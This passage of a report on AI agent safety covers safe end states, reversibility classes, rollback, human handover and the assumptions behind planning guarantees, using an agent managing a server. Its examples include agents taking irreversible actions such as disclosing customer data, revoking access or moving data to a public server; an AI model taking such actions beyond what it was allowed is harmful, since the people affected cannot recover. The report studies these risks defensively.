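With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this is positive when n is seven or more, so the guardrail would classify a doomed state as safe. With γ = 0.99, the same happens when n is 69 or more. A trainer who wants to catch a slow outage has to choose a discount factor that accounts for how long the outage takes to occur.

### What an agent could use as a safe end state

For most agents, nobody has calculated a safe set. A designer could instead choose end states that are easy to recognise and allow recovery, such as those where a backup exists or the agent's changes can be reversed.

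*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how far the agent can undo them. The examples from the server are this report's additions.

| Class | What recovery requires | Possible example on the server |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Reading the free disk space |
| R1 | Restoring a recorded earlier state | Editing a private settings file after saving a copy |
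| R2 | A further action with a known, limited cost | Renting extra storage that the agent can cancel for a fee |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Revoking a colleague's access |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Sending customer data to an outsider |

An action belongs in R1 only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent has the authority to restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup cannot undo disclosure, because the people who read a message still know what it said.

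Their experiments show how a seemingly simple undo can fail. In one, an agent edited a file, a colleague then changed another part of it, and the experimenters restored the copy the agent had saved before its edit. In every case, this removed the colleague's work along with the agent's edit. A procedure that merged the versions kept the colleague's work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs. If they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In another experiment, deleting a newly created database table also deleted a row that somebody had added in the meantime. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a check that compared only the two states would have passed.

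Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can call, but these classifications are provisional. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance, the new classification matched the original for only 75.

Requiring actions to be reversible would not by itself stop the server agent from postponing the outage, and it could make matters worse. Deleting temporary files is easy to reverse if the agent keeps a copy on another machine. Migration takes the service offline, and Waghmare and Sufi put changes to availability in R3. Their suggested rules would let the agent delete the files without asking, but require it to get permission to migrate. Even if the agent could restore every deleted file, it could not go back to before the fifth step, so its plan has to end in a state where migration is still possible and the data is intact.

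For the same reason, a designer cannot always determine in advance how reversible an action will be. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines a *reversibility ratio* for each task and treats it as a fixed property of the task's tools, known before the agent starts. A fixed ratio suits tools whose effects stay equally easy to undo, but an agent that can cancel an order only until Friday needs a rule that takes the date into account.

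### Rollback and handover

A plan ends in a safer state when its rollback has been tested than when it relies on a backup that nobody has tried to restore. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer covered undoing effects outside the agent, such as payments.

Existing systems differ in what they can restore. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the environment and the agent's context to an earlier checkpoint, while keeping a record of what went wrong. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a rollback tool and instructions to use it when, for example, its recent actions repeat without progress. A long series of deletions might prompt the server agent to roll back. But restoring last week's server would lose a week of customers' data, and it would still be too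 late to migrate.

When an agent can't restore a snapshot, it may be able to compensate with an opposite action, such as refunding a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that do this. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS has a separate agent that undoes recorded actions. According to *POLAR*, people can examine the rollback in such systems only after it has run. A plan that relies on rollback to end in a safe state requires confirmation beforehand that the rollback will work.

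*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that compensation can itself fail. It adds that repeating a failed request is safe only if the agent has evidence that the first request never took effect, that a repeat does no harm, or that the receiving system will ignore duplicates. Before treating such a state as safe, the agent could test the rollback on a copy of the system that includes later changes by other people.

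The last candidate is a handover to a person. In the server example, this is safe if somebody has accepted the job, has the access to migrate the data and can do so by step five. Sending an alert is not enough. In the vending test with Claude Opus 5, a plan that ended with a report to management would have left an unsafe state, because nobody acted on such reports. The handover should also happen early enough for the agent to act if the person refuses. If the agent hands over at step four and hears a refusal at step five, it can still migrate the data itself.

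### What the guarantee assumes

The proof of recursive feasibility assumes that the first plan is acceptable. If the agent starts after the chance to migrate has passed and with no files left to delete, no terminal set can help. The proof also requires that the terminal set is actually viable and that the model is accurate enough for its errors not to matter. For the last condition, *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) assumes that there are no disturbances or modelling errors.

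Viability is hard to establish even for machines with known equations. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* calls the calculation extremely challenging, if not impossible, for nonlinear systems. Engineers can use a resting state as the terminal set instead, but the controller may then be able to start from far fewer states. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that an approximate set may not be viable, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

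One workaround is to allow plans that end outside the safe set but give them a large penalty. In the server example, with a planning depth of three, any penalty above 3 would make the agent migrate at the third step. The penalty lets the agent act even when no fully acceptable plan exists, but the agent may also accept an unsafe ending if the alternative scores badly enough.

The assumption about the model is least reliable in open environments. The server agent relies on being able to migrate later, but another team might take the spare disk. If there is a 10 percent chance of this at each step, an agent that delays twice has a 19 percent chance of losing the option to migrate. The growth forecast may also be wrong. The agent with a depth of one achieves its total of 6 only if the forecast is exact, because it waits until the step in which the disk would fill. If the disk filled one step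 earlier than predicted, the outage would happen before the agent acted.

Better world models would reduce these errors. For instance, *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) pairs a language model with a small model trained on observed state changes. But no model of the server can rule out a decision that another team hasn't made yet, so the designer should also add a safety margin. If every plan must end with at least two remaining chances to migrate, the agent with a depth of three deletes once and migrates at the second step, for a total of 5. It can then lose one of those chances and still avoid the outage.

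Finally, the guarantee covers only harms that the designer has included. If the terminal set is defined only by disk space and migration, a plan that moves all the data to a public server would satisfy it, even though the data would no longer be confidential. Engineers can list the temperatures and pressures that must stay within limits in a chemical plant, but an agent with access to email, payments and other people's files can cause harms that nobody listed. Some of these harms, such as disclosing confidential data, leave no safe state to return to.
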